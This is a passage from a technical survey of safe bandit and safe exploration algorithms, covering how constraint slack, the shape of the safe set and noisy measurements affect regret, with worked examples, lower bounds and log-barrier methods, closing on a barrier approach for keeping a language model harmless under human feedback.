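In the running example, with δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the condition on T requires about 2,400 rounds. If the limit were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the minimum would be about 200,000. The increase is more than 64-fold because the confidence radius also grows with T. The algorithm might do well in shorter runs, but the theorem doesn't bound its regret there. Beyond the minimum horizon, the regret bound grows only as 1/Δ. If the learner also adapts T_0 to the slack, balancing exploration against margin makes its regret grow as Δ^{−2/3}.

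Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm and OSOCO both leave the first ball as soon as the data allow. Their theorems need no long minimum horizon, and their leading regret terms grow as 1/Δ, so halving the slack at most doubles the bound. In Hutchinson and colleagues' bound for OSOCO, the slack affects only the regret from shrinking actions, through the factor 1/b_min. Sridharan and Yoo's bound has the same form. It is of order (d/b)√T, where b is both the slack and the radius of the first safe ball.

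### A first step ten times smaller

In the running example, suppose the learner knows only that a ≤ 20, instead of a ≤ 2. The slack at x = 0 and the best action are both still 0.5, but the first certified action falls from 0.25 to 0.025. A learner that stays at 0.025 needs 10,000 rounds instead of 100 to reach a standard error of 0.04.

A learner that recomputes its certified limit after every round avoids most of this regret. With error-free data and a margin that is valid at all rounds, the limit passes 0.25 after 17 rounds, when total regret is only about 6.

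| | a ≤ 2 | a ≤ 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First certified action | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Plays there for a standard error of 0.04 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Regret after a million rounds, explore-first with the best T_0 | 6,500 | 37,000 |
| Regret after a million rounds, limit updated every round | 1,300 | 1,400 |

The explore-first figures use a margin of two standard errors, which favours that method, and its best T_0 rises from 8,600 to about 26,000.

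The learner escapes because it needs very little accuracy at the start. Suppose its current upper bound on the slope is U, so that it can play at distance Δ/U. After n plays there, the standard error of the slope is RU/(Δ√n). To halve U while U is still far above the true slope, the learner needs two standard errors to be at most U/2, which takes

n = 16R²/Δ²

plays. U has cancelled, so each halving takes the same number of rounds, however small the first step was. In the running example the formula gives 0.64, which means that a single play is enough. With the wider margin that holds at all rounds, it takes three or four.

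A loose prior bound therefore adds only a few halvings, about 3.3 if it is loose by a factor of ten. A small slack is more serious because it slows every halving. With noise of 0.1, each halving takes 64 rounds if the slack is 0.05 and 6,400 rounds if it is 0.005.

A remark by Sridharan and Yoo fits this pattern. If the first safe set contains only the actions with |x₁| + … + |x_d| ≤ b, instead of the whole ball of radius b, the learner's bound on the length of f rises from 1 to √d, but the eluder dimension grows only by a factor of order log d.

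The learner needs to choose the penalty λ carefully when the prior is loose, because the confidence radius includes the term √λ·S. The last row of the table assumes that the learner lowers λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 to keep this term at 0.2. If λ stayed at 0.01, the term would be 2 and the regret would be about 5,000.

### Which part of the cost is unavoidable

The results so far are for particular algorithms, but Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) also prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. It covers bandits with K separate options and a limit on the average cost of the learner's distribution over them. Every algorithm has regret at least of the order of the larger of √(KT) and 1/Δ² on some problem of this kind.

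To obtain the 1/Δ² part, they compare two problems that differ only in the mean cost of one option. In one problem, this cost is Δ below the limit and the option is the best choice. In the other, it is 2Δ above the limit and a different option makes better use of the cost allowance. The learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² trials to tell the problems apart, and in the second problem each trial loses reward. (The proof uses mean rewards of up to 4, although the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Rescaling them changes the constant but not the order.)

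So some regret of order 1/Δ² is unavoidable. But the lower bound is the maximum of this term and √(KT), and √(KT) is larger once T exceeds about 1/(KΔ⁴). The bound therefore doesn't show whether the 1/Δ factor on √T in the upper bounds is necessary.

A short calculation shows that it does in the worst case when the limit applies to the mean cost of every action. Let x lie between 0 and 1, let the reward be x, and let the constraint be ax ≤ b. The learner starts from x = 0 with slack b. Suppose the true a equals b, so the best safe action is 1.

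1. After t rounds with normally distributed noise, the learner cannot reliably distinguish a = b from a = b + ε, where ε = R/√t. The probability of any event differs by at most 1/2 between the two cases.
2. If a = b + ε, the largest safe action is b/(b + ε), and the learner may exceed it with probability at most δ.
3. If a = b, the learner therefore exceeds b/(b + ε) with probability at most δ + 1/2. Otherwise it falls short of the best action by at least ε/(b + ε) = R/(b√t + R).

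Summing over the rounds gives an expected regret of at least about

(1 − 2δ)·R√T/b,

once T is much larger than (R/b)². With R = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, this is about 180 for a slack of 0.5 and about 1,800 for a slack of 0.05.

The worst case is a constraint that rises slowly, because a small error in the slope then moves the boundary a long way. In the running example, the slope a stays at 1, and lowering the limit brings the best action closer to the start. A learner that updates every round falls short by about β/√t at round t whatever the limit is, so the slack doesn't affect the leading term of its regret.

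The starting action's mean reward also matters. In *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) study a learner that can query a quantum simulation of the system, which lets it estimate a mean to accuracy ε with about 1/ε queries instead of the roughly 1/ε² that ordinary sampling takes. Let g be the difference in mean reward between the best safe action and the starting action. They prove that, on some problem with two dimensions and one constraint, a safe learner has regret of order g·min(T, 1/Δ) with probability at least one half, even if it knows the slack exactly. They leave open whether 1/Δ must also multiply the other factors in their upper bound.

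In that upper bound, the slack appears only in the ratio g/Δ. The bound they list for S-COLTS, a classical method based on Thompson sampling, is of order

(1 + g/Δ)·√(d³T) + d²g/Δ²,

up to logarithmic factors. In both bounds, g multiplies every term that contains the slack. A small slack therefore does little harm if the starting action is already nearly as good as the best one, because the learner then loses little by staying close to it.

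### Where the slack comes from

Sometimes the learner knows the slack without any data. If the constraint is linear and the starting action is the origin, the constraint value there is zero for every parameter, so the slack equals the known limit. Otherwise, someone has to estimate it.

The most natural source for an estimate of the slack is the record of an existing policy, as Chaudhary and Kalathil suggest. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 1,600 past readings at the starting action determine its constraint value to within 0.005, at two standard errors. If the operator always took the same action, however, the record shows how much slack there is but not how quickly a change of action would use it up. To learn that, the operator needs past variation in the actions or a prior bound such as S, which might come from engineering knowledge. If the operator overestimates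 the slack, even the first perturbations may be unsafe.

Without records, the learner can estimate the slack online by repeating the starting action, which is safe even if its slack is unknown. Pacchiano and colleagues describe a stopping rule for this. Let ĉ be the average cost after n plays, and let h = √(2 log(1/δ)/n) be the half-width of its confidence interval. The learner stops as soon as ĉ + 3h ≤ τ, where τ is the limit. With high probability, it stops after between 8 log(1/δ)/Δ² and 32 log(1/δ)/Δ² plays, where Δ is the true slack, and at that point 2h is between Δ/2 and Δ. The learner then uses 2h in place of Δ.

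The paper sets δ = 1/T². For a million rounds and noise of 0.1, the rule requires between 9 and 35 plays of the starting action if the slack is 0.5, and between about 900 and 3,500 if it is 0.05. The learner loses the reward gap g on each play. If the slack is zero, the learner plays the starting action for the whole run.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the slack within the main algorithm. At the start of each stage, their learner computes a lower confidence bound on the slack and compares it with three times the largest error that its randomised estimates could produce at the starting action. If the bound is smaller, the stage is a warm-up stage, and the learner plays only the starting action. Otherwise, it picks a promising action and moves from the starting action towards it as far as its conservative test allows.

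Warm-up stages can return later in the run because the confidence radius grows slowly with the number of stages. Even so, they use on the order of 1/Δ queries in total, ignoring logarithmic factors and any dependence on the dimension and the number of constraints. The classical rule needs on the order of 1/Δ² because ordinary averages converge more slowly.

### Limits set by a baseline's reward

In a conservative bandit, the limit depends on an existing policy, the baseline. For example, a recommender system that is trying out alternatives might have to satisfy its users nearly as well as the current system does. In the stage-wise version, the expected reward in every round must be at least (1 − α)r_b, where r_b is the baseline's expected reward and α is between 0 and 1.

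The baseline is then also the safe starting action, with slack αr_b. The slack is positive whenever the baseline earns any reward, and the learner can calculate it if it knows r_b, for example from past data. With r_b = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the slack is 0.05.

Unlike the stage-wise version, the older cumulative version lets the learner carry slack over from earlier rounds, which makes it much looser. It requires only that the learner's total reward stay above the fraction 1 − α of the baseline's total. With the same numbers, each round of baseline play adds 0.05 of slack, so after nine such rounds the learner can play an action that earns nothing.

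*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, the 2025 paper on a network of learners, uses the stage-wise version. When the learners know too little, they play

x = (1 − γ)x_b + γζ, with γ = αr_min/(S + r_max),

where x_b is the baseline action, ζ is a random vector of length 1, S bounds the length of the reward vector, and r_min and r_max are known bounds on r_b. The expected reward of this action is at least (1 − γ)r_b − γS, which equals r_b − γ(r_b + S). By the choice of γ, this is at least (1 − α)r_b.

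The r_max term in the denominator is necessary. Rewriting the lower limit on reward as an upper limit on cost makes the constraint value at the baseline −r_b, and SO-PGD's mixing rule can fail when this value is negative. With S = 1, setting γ to the slack divided by S would give 0.05, and the expected reward could then fall to 0.425, below the required 0.45. If r_min and r_max both equal 0.5, the paper's rule gives γ = 0.033, which keeps the expected reward at or above 0.45.

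Conservative bandits are easier than general safe bandits in one respect. The best action earns at least as much as the baseline, so it lies well inside the safe set. If κ is the difference between its reward and r_b, the safety gap is κ + αr_b. The learners therefore stop the conservative play once the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix V reaches

(2Lβ/(κ_min + αr_min))²,

where κ_min is a known lower bound on κ, possibly zero. From then on, the pessimistic set contains the best action, and the learners can use ordinary optimism inside that set. Safety adds only lower-order regret, according to the paper.

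The regret from conservative rounds still depends on α. Each conservative round raises the smallest eigenvalue by at least γ²/d on average, and γ is proportional to α. Halving α therefore multiplies the number of conservative rounds by about 4 if the baseline is much worse than the best action and κ_min reflects this. If the baseline is nearly as good as the best action, the factor is up to 16, but each conservative round then adds little regret.

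## How the shape of the safe set changes the rate, and when learning is impossible

Once the learner has moved away from its starting action, the regret added by a safety margin depends on the shape of the safe set near the best action. A margin of width Δ adds little regret along a smooth edge but much more in a narrow corner, because the learner has to keep its distance from two sides at once. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, measure this effect with a quantity they call sharpness and use it to bound the regret.

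### The sharpness of discs, corners and cusps

Take a closed, bounded set D and remove a margin of width Δ all along its boundary. This leaves the set D_Δ, which contains every point whose surrounding ball of radius Δ lies inside D. The sharpness of D is the distance from the worst-placed point of D to this remaining set:

Sharp(Δ) = max over x in D of the distance from x to D_Δ.

For a disc, the remaining set is a smaller disc with the same centre, so the sharpness is Δ. For a corner with angle θ, the tip is the point farthest from the remaining set. A point on the corner's bisector at distance s from the tip is s·sin(θ/2) from each side. The nearest remaining point is therefore Δ/sin(θ/2) from the tip, which is about 1.41Δ for a right angle and 5.8Δ for an angle of 20 degrees.

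In a cusp, the two sides meet at an angle of zero, as in the region where |x₂| ≤ x₁² and 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1. At a small distance s from the tip, the sides are only about s² from the center line, so a margin of Δ removes everything up to s ≈ √Δ. Halving Δ therefore reduces the loss by only 29%.

| Shape at the worst point | Sharpness | Loss at Δ = 0.01 | Explore-first regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | Δ | 0.010 | T^{2/3} |
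| Right-angled corner | 1.41Δ | 0.014 | T^{2/3} |
| 20-degree corner | 5.8Δ | 0.058 | T^{2/3} |
| Cusp with sides x₁² | about Δ^{1/2} | 0.10 | T^{4/5} |
| Cusp with sides x₁³ | about Δ^{1/3} | 0.22 | T^{6/7} |

Convex sets have no cusps, and Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh prove that every closed, bounded convex set with a non-empty interior has sharpness at most proportional to Δ. Their proof fits small polytopes into the set. A shorter argument uses a ball of radius H, centred at a point c, that lies in the set. If any point x of the set is moved a fraction Δ/H of the way towards c, then by convexity the set contains a ball of radius Δ around the new point. The distance moved is Δ‖x − c‖/H, so the sharpness is at most Δ times the set's diameter divided by H. The constant is large for long, thin sets, but the loss still shrinks in proportion to the margin.

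For a polytope in m dimensions, they bound the sharpness by √m·K·Δ. K is the largest condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value) of any m linearly independent constraints. A large K means some constraints are nearly parallel. With constraint vectors of length 1, the bound is exact for a right-angled corner in the plane and gives 8.0Δ for a 20-degree corner, where the true value is 5.8Δ. The constraint vectors need to be put on the same scale first, because rewriting x₁ ≤ 1 as 100x₁ ≤ 100 raises K from 1 to 100 at the corner of a square without changing the square.

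### From sharpness to regret

In their model, an action x produces a response Θx with n coordinates. The learner knows which responses are safe but not the matrix Θ, and it sees each response with noise. The reward is a known function of the response and changes by at most M per unit of distance. The earlier linear constraint fits this pattern, with Θ in place of A.

The algorithm explores at random for T′ rounds inside a set that it knows to be safe. After that, it plays the certified action that looks best under the most favourable Θ in the confidence set. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret is at most

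2M√n·LS·T′ + M(T − T′)·Sharp(ℓ) + a term of order √T, with ℓ = √8·β_T·L/√(2λ + ρT′).

The margin ℓ has the same form as in SO-PGD. The number ρ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected matrix xxᵀ during exploration, so it measures how well the exploratory actions cover all directions. Sharp refers to the set of safe responses that the available actions can produce. The theorem removes a cube-shaped margin instead of a ball-shaped one, which changes the constants in the table but not the powers of Δ. Exploration must also last until ℓ is small enough that removing the margin leaves part of the set, so the learner needs a lower bound on the widest margin the set can lose without becoming empty.

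If Sharp(Δ) is of order Δ^α, the explore-first balance is now between T′ and T·(T′)^{−α/2}. The two are equal when

T′ = T^{2/(2+α)},

and the regret is of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. For convex sets α = 1, which gives T^{2/3}. The cusp with α = 1/2 gives T^{4/5}. At a million rounds, and ignoring constants, this is about 63,000 instead of 10,000.

These are upper bounds for a method that explores first. The algorithm updates its sets after exploration, but the proof bounds the regret added by the margin using the margin's width at the end of exploration. A fixed linear constraint can produce arbitrarily narrow corners, and OSOCO, the method of Hutchinson and colleagues that learns the constraint while optimising, still achieves √T regret in that case. The shape then affects the regret through the slack of the safe starting action. In a long, thin triangle, no action is far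 from all three sides, so every safe starting action has little slack.

A cusp would probably also slow down a learner that keeps updating. If the margin shrinks like 1/√t, the learner falls short by about t^{−α/2} in round t, which adds up to order T^{1−α/2} over T rounds. That is √T for convex sets (α = 1) and T^{3/4} for the cusp with α = 1/2. This assumes that the margin keeps shrinking at the same rate when the learner plays actions near the cusp, which would need a separate proof.

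Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh tested their algorithm on three polytopes in three dimensions, with six runs on each. The first was an octahedron with its tips 10 units from the centre. The second and third were the same except that one pair of tips was stretched to 20 and 30 units. The reward was highest at a tip of that pair, where the sharpness is 1.7Δ, 3.0Δ and 4.4Δ in the three sets. Each run lasted 1,000 rounds, including 100 of exploration, and the plotted regret covers only the rounds after exploration. The researchers conclude that the results support sublinear regret and that sharpness affects performance.

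The experiment does not isolate sharpness, because the best reward also rises from 10 to 20 to 30 across the three sets. A given margin reduces the reward more in the sharper sets, but by a slightly smaller share of the best reward. The widest possible margin was also meant to be equal across the sets, but by the paper's Euclidean measure it is about 5.8, 6.7 and 6.9, not 10 in each case as the paper states. Every run has the same length, so the experiment cannot distinguish T^{2/3} from √T.

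Later work uses sharpness for the same purpose. For example, *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (2025) uses it to bound the distance from the best response of a group of agents to the shrunken safe set, when that set is a polytope.

### Why star-shaped action sets help

The methods that reach √T scale a promising but possibly unsafe action back towards the safe starting action x^s, which works only if the scaled-back action is available. Star-convex sets guarantee this because they contain the whole line segment from x^s to each of their points.

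Let c₀ and c be the constraint values at x^s and at some other action x. If the constraint is linear, the action a fraction γ of the way from x^s to x has constraint value

(1 − γ)c₀ + γc.

When x^s has some slack, the learner can certify that the action (1 − γ)x^s + γx is safe for a small enough γ, even if x itself might be unsafe. Playing this action also gives the learner information about x. If c₀ and c are the constraint values at x^s and x, the learner can subtract (1 − γ)c₀ from a reading and divide by γ to get c plus noise that is 1/γ times as large. At γ = 0.1, 100 readings give as much information about c as one reading at x. The learner can therefore approach any action step by step.

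A star-shaped set need not be convex. It may have narrow spikes or consist of a few line segments that meet at x^s. The regret bounds in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* hold for such sets without any sharpness term, because the learner knows the action set and needs a margin only against the unknown linear constraint.

Gaps in the action set can be harmless or can make learning impossible, depending on where they are. In the running example, the constraint is a·x ≤ 0.5, where the true value of a is 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the margin is two standard errors. Suppose the estimate is exactly right and the learner can choose any action up to 0.3, plus the actions listed here.

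| Actions available beyond 0.3 | Plays at 0.3 before the learner can cross the gap |
|---|---|
| Everything from 0.45 to 1 | 36 |
| Only 0.48 | 256 |
| Only 0.5 | Never |

The learner can play 0.45 once it knows that a is at most 1.11, but to play 0.5 it would need to know that a is at most 1, which no amount of noisy data can establish. For a fixed horizon and a small enough ε, the readings have almost the same distribution when a = 1 as when a = 1 + ε, but 0.5 is unsafe in the second case. A learner that satisfies per-round feasibility can therefore play 0.5 with probability at most δ when a = 1. Its expected regret is at least (1 − δ)·0.2·T, or 1,900 after 10,000 rounds with δ = 0.05.

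If the learner could choose any action between 0.3 and 0.5, it would approach 0.5 gradually and its regret would grow only like √T. The growth rate depends on whether actions just short of the limit are available.

### A local substitute for star-shaped sets

In *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into an assumption for reinforcement learning, where each action also affects the learner's next state. In a linear Markov decision process, the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear functions of a known feature vector of the state and action. This feature vector corresponds to x. The cost must stay below a limit τ at every step.

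Their example is a car approaching an intersection as another car is coming. It can drive slowly and let the other car pass, or accelerate and merge ahead of it. A separate module blocks the actions in between because they risk a collision, which leaves two disconnected sets of available actions.

Instead of a star-shaped set, Roknilamouki and colleagues require two local properties, with the cost of the safe action set to zero:

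- In every state, the learner can vary the safe action's features by a small distance ε in all directions that the model allows.
- If an available action costs between τ − ι and τ, the learner can also scale it back towards the safe action until the cost has fallen to τ − ι.

Away from these regions, the set can have any shape. In the one-dimensional example, the interval from 0.45 to 1 has the second property with ι = 0.05. The isolated action 0.48 has it for any ι below 0.02, because no available action then has a constraint value between 0.5 − ι and 0.5. The isolated action 0.5 does not have it for any positive ι.

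The learner first explores close to the safe action for a number of episodes of order dβ²/(ε²ι²), where β is the radius of the confidence set for the cost. Its error is then small enough for it to certify every action that costs at most τ − ι, on either side of a gap. It can reach actions closer to the limit by scaling, as before. Over K episodes, the regret is of order √K plus an exploration term of order 1/(ε²ι²), ignoring logarithmic factors and the other parameters. The length of the exploration phase grows only logarithmically with K, so the regret does not return to the T^{2/3} rate. But the learner must know ε and ι to choose that length, and both can be very small.

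Gaps also cause a problem for the proof that does not arise in bandits. The proof has to control every function the learner might end up with as its estimate of future reward. It does this by approximating all these functions with a finite list, and the length of the shortest such list is the covering number. Each function gives the best reward obtainable from a state with the actions certified there. If the available actions are those from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, a tiny change in the cost estimate can certify or exclude the whole upper group, which changes the best reward by at least a third. Roknilamouki and colleagues construct a case where the covering number is at least the number of states, which may be infinite.

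With a star-shaped set, a small change in the estimate moves the best certified action only a little, so the learner needs no separate exploration phase. Roknilamouki and colleagues found an error in an earlier analysis of this case, which used a covering argument from unconstrained reinforcement learning. Their corrected regret bound has an extra factor of √(log(1/τ)).

In a simulation of the merging car, the learner satisfied its lane-keeping constraint for every length of exploration tested. Its regret was sublinear with 2,000 episodes of exploration.

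### When the certified set cannot grow

The isolated action at 0.5 was out of reach because the data were noisy. In other problems, even perfect data would not help. The lower bound of Sridharan and Yoo for a starting set that cannot grow, mentioned in the discussion of slack, covers this situation. It requires a set P* of actions with three properties:

1. Every action in P* is safe.
2. For every action outside P*, some constraint function in the learner's class agrees with the true one everywhere on P* but makes that action unsafe.
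3. The best safe action has a loss at least c* lower than any action in P*.

A learner that starts with P* and plays only actions guaranteed to be safe has regret at least c*T, because even exact constraint values on P* would not let it certify that any action outside P* is safe.

The simplest case has two unrelated arms. The learner knows that arm 1 is safe and has never tried arm 2. An arm is safe if its constraint value is at most 0. Arm 1 has value −0.5 and a loss of 0.7, while arm 2 has a loss of 0.2. If arm 2 also has value −0.5, it is the best safe action. But the learner can't infer arm 2's value from arm 1's, and it could be an unsafe +0.5. The set containing only arm 1 therefore has all three properties with c* = 0.5, and the regret after 10,000 rounds is at least 5,000.

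Allowing a failure probability δ hardly changes this. The learner cannot tell from its readings whether arm 2 is safe before pulling it, just as it cannot tell what lies beyond a starting action that has no slack. It may therefore pull arm 2 with probability at most δ, even if the arm is safe. Its expected regret is then at least (1 − δ)·c*·T, which is 4,750 for δ = 0.05.

δ can matter a lot when there are many untried arms. Suppose there are 100, all with a loss of 0.2, and the learner knows that at most one is unsafe. It cannot certify any particular arm, so the three properties still hold. But if it picks one at random and plays it in every round, it breaks the constraint with probability at most 1%. That meets a guarantee with δ = 0.05, and if all the arms are safe, the regret is zero. The c*T bound therefore applies to learners that must certify each action, not to every learner that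 satisfies per-round feasibility.

Prior knowledge that connects the arms can also remove the obstacle. For finite action sets, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two constraint functions in the class differ by at least Δ₀ on some action that is safe from the start. In the two-arm problem, suppose the learner knows that arm 1 has constraint value −0.5 if arm 2 is safe and −0.4 if it is not. With noise of 0.1, about 22 plays of arm 1 distinguish the two cases with a 1% chance of error. If arm 2 is safe, those plays add 11 to the regret, compared with 5,000 without the connection. A linear constraint connects the actions automatically, since a reading at one action narrows the possible values at others.

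### When safe experiments run out

A learner may also have informative safe actions but be unable to repeat them often enough. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies systems in which experiments use up a safety reserve. In one example, a controller sends a device a command u_t between 0 and U in each round and earns a reward of u_t. The device starts with thermal headroom d₀, which must never fall below zero. Each command heats the device and reduces the headroom by θu_t². The controller then observes θu_t plus noise with standard deviation σ.

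A healthy device has θ = 0 and can run at full power forever. A worn device has some known θ > 0. Until the controller can rule out wear, it has to keep the sum of u_t² below d₀/θ. Both the heat and the information from a command grow with u_t², so weaker commands do not allow the controller to learn more in total. The evidence it can collect, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the readings from the two devices, is at most

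I = θd₀/(2σ²),

however long the run lasts. The reading from the first command that exceeds the worn device's budget comes too late, since by then the damage is done if the device is worn.

Let η be the permitted probability of a violation. Saligrama proves that on the healthy device, the regret is at least

G·(½e^{−I} − η) − UTη, where G = UT − √(Td₀/θ)

is the reward that the controller forgoes if it stays within the worn device's budget. (This assumes that T is long enough for that budget to matter.) With U, d₀, θ and σ all equal to 1, a horizon of 10,000 and η = 1/T², the regret is at least about 3,000.

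Sridharan and Yoo's result does not cover this case, because one exact reading at a small, safe command would reveal whether the device is worn. The obstacle here is noise combined with a limited reserve, and it depends strongly on the parameter values. If σ is 0.1, I rises to 50 and the lower bound is no longer informative at any realistic horizon. For a fixed η of 0.05, the bound can be positive only if I is below about 1.6. The proof of linear regret as T grows relies on η shrinking with T, since the controller then needs more and more evidence from a fixed reserve.

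The obstacle disappears if the controller can repeat a safe and informative experiment without using up the reserve. In Saligrama's braking example, maximal braking is such an experiment, and a controller based on confidence sets has regret of order √(T log T).

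## Curved constraints: barriers, several measurements and feasibility steps

If the constraint g(x) ≤ 0 is curved and has no known formula, a measurement lets the learner certify only a small region near its current action. The learner then moves within that region and measures again.

### The log barrier

Suppose first that the loss f is the same in every round and that there are m constraints g_i(x) ≤ 0. Write α_i = −g_i(x) for the distance to limit i, measured in units of the constraint. The log barrier method drops the constraints and instead minimises

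B(x) = f(x) − η Σ log(−g_i(x)),

where η > 0 is a small weight. As x approaches the boundary, one of the α_i goes to zero and B(x) goes to infinity. The gradient of B is

∇B(x) = ∇f(x) + η Σ ∇g_i(x)/α_i,

and the learner moves against it. Since ∇g_i points towards the boundary, the second term pushes the learner away from it. The push is proportional to 1/α_i, so it doubles each time the distance halves.

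In the running example, the true constraint is x ≤ 0.5 and the loss is −x, so the slope of B is −1 + η/α, which is zero at α = η. With η = 0.01, the learner settles at 0.49 and incurs 0.01 more loss per round than the best safe action. More generally, if the loss and the constraints are convex, the loss at the minimiser of B is at most mη above that of the best safe action.

### Why the barrier needs a step limit

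The barrier is infinitely high at the boundary, but a learner that takes steps of finite length can jump over it. At x = 0.3, the slope of B is −0.95, and a step size of 0.5 takes the learner to 0.775. There α is negative, so the repulsion has changed sign and pushes the learner further out. Very close to the boundary, the repulsion is so strong that the learner may break some other constraint. At x = 0.4999, the slope is 99, and the same step size sends the learner back to about −49.

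Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization*, therefore limit the length of every step. Let α be the smallest of the α_i, and let L bound the slope of every constraint. At any point y within α/(2L) of x,

g_i(y) ≤ g_i(x) + L‖y − x‖ ≤ −α_i + α/2 ≤ −α_i/2.

The learner therefore keeps at least half of its distance to every limit. With α = 0.2 and L = 2, it may move by 0.05, and a distance of at least 0.1 remains. This holds for any step direction, so a step stays safe even if a poor gradient estimate wastes it.

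A step limit without a barrier is also safe, but it can leave the learner stuck. Suppose the loss is −x₁ − 0.5x₂, x₂ must lie between 0 and 1, and the unknown constraint is x₁ ≤ 0.5. The best action is then (0.5, 1). Plain gradient descent from (0.3, 0) moves towards (0.5, 0.1), but its steps shrink with the remaining distance to the constraint boundary, so it never gets past that point. With the barrier, the repulsion cancels the pull towards the boundary once α has fallen to η, and the learner then moves along the boundary towards larger x₂.

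Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the learner then always keeps a distance of at least

½·(p/(4L(2m + 1)))^m · η.

They assume that near the boundary there is always a direction in which the values of all nearby constraints fall at a rate of at least p. For convex constraints this follows from the slack of the safe starting action, and p is proportional to that slack. The guaranteed distance from the boundary shrinks quickly as constraints are added. Even in the best case, p = L, it is about 0.04η for one constraint but only 0.0000003η for four. The learner may stay much further away in practice, but the constants in the convergence rates depend on this worst case.

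The 2022 paper also replaces the slope bound with the assumption that each constraint is M-smooth. If θ is the slope of the constraint in the direction of the step, the step may have length

α/(2|θ| + √(αM)).

With α = 0.2 and M = 2, a learner that moves parallel to the boundary (θ = 0) may take a step of up to 0.32, six times what the slope bound allowed. If it moves straight toward the boundary (θ = 2), the limit is 0.043, slightly less than the slope bound allowed. The learner can therefore move quickly along the boundary, where it spends much of its time.

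### What noise does to the barrier

With noisy readings the learner doesn't know α, so it uses a lower confidence bound instead. It measures each constraint n times at the current point, averages the readings, and subtracts a margin:

α_low = (average distance) − σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n),

where σ measures the noise. (The 2019 paper leaves out the 2 under the root. With normally distributed noise, a bound meant to fail 1% of the time would then fail 1.6% of the time.) The learner puts α_low into the step limit, so an uncertain learner takes shorter steps.

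Usmanova and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability by the number of steps times the number of constraints, so that the guarantee covers the whole run. For 1,000 steps, one constraint and an overall δ of 0.05, each bound may fail with probability 0.00005. A hundred readings with noise of 0.1 then give a margin of about 0.045. If the average distance is 0.2, the learner subtracts this margin and uses 0.155, which lowers its step limit from 0.05 to 0.039.

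This margin worsens the learner's performance only slightly. The gradient of the barrier is a bigger problem because it contains 1/α, so an error of e in α changes the repulsion by about ηLe/α². If L = 1 and the learner is at its resting distance, with α = η = 0.01, estimating the repulsion to within 0.01 requires estimating α to within 0.0001. With noise of 0.1, that takes a million readings at a single point.

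If the learner can't observe gradients, it has to estimate them from values at nearby points, which must also be safe. Usmanova and colleagues choose these points at random on a small sphere around the current action and apply the step limit to the sphere's radius. They avoid the more common normal distribution because it would occasionally place a measurement far away, outside the safe set.

### How many measurements the barrier method takes

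The 2022 method, LB-SGD, reaches accuracy ε after the following numbers of measurements, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Steps | Measurements per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or constraints not convex | 1/ε³ | d²/ε⁴ | d²/ε⁷ |
| Convex | 1/ε² | d²/ε⁴ | d²/ε⁶ |
| Strongly convex | 1/ε | d²/ε⁴ | d²/ε⁵ |

In the convex cases, accuracy ε means that the loss is within ε of the best safe loss. In the non-convex case, the learner finds only a point where the conditions for a local optimum hold to within ε. For a similar result with a single constraint, the 2019 method needed d³/ε⁷ noisy measurements or d/ε³ exact ones.

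For convex problems, halving ε multiplies the number of measurements by 64. Usmanova and colleagues compare this with d²/ε³ for a practical method that knows the constraints, and attribute the extra factor of 1/ε³ to the need to stay safe. But both counts are upper bounds, and they know of no lower bound for convex problems with unknown constraints, so some of the extra factor may come from the barrier method itself.

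These results show convergence on a fixed objective and don't bound regret against changing losses. If the loss is fixed and convex, a learner could still use LB-SGD as an explore-first method, running it to accuracy ε and repeating the resulting point for the remaining rounds. Its regret would be about 1/ε⁶ + εT. The best choice, ε = T^{−1/7}, gives regret of order T^{6/7}, far above the √T rates for linear constraints. This bound doesn't follow if an adversary changes the losses.

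### Barrier methods in experiments

Usmanova and colleagues first tested their 2019 method on a simulated cutting machine. The method adjusted the cutting speed and feed rate to lower production costs while keeping the product's roughness below a limit. In 20 runs with noisy measurements, it reached a local optimum each time without breaking the constraint.

LB-SGD can handle much larger problems because each step only requires an average and a gradient update. With the same number of measurements in a 20-dimensional test with the optimum on the boundary, it took 2.7 seconds, while LineBO, a Gaussian-process method that searches along one line at a time, took 1,038 seconds. LineBO also tended to get stuck at the wrong point on the boundary, since few directions from there are both safe and useful. It did well when the boundary was far from the optimum.

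The largest test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot's policy, the rule that maps camera images to movements, had about 588,400 parameters. To get a safe starting policy, the researchers first trained each of three robots on an easy version with a large goal area, then switched to a smaller goal. Over five random seeds per robot, LB-SGD kept the expected cost within its limit after the switch. An augmented Lagrangian method, which learns how heavily to penalise violations, exceeded the limit while adjusting its penalty but ended with slightly better performance. The safety theorem doesn't cover this experiment because the constraint estimates came from a learned model of the environment and could be biased in ways the confidence bound doesn't account for.

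### A barrier for human feedback

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the barrier to a setting where the learner never sees a numerical constraint value. The goal is to make a language model more helpful while keeping its average harmlessness score above a threshold. People judge whether individual responses are harmless enough, and the learner uses the frequency of "yes" answers to estimate how far the average score is from the threshold. As with the noisy alarm described earlier, this requires a known formula linking the score to the probability of a "yes".

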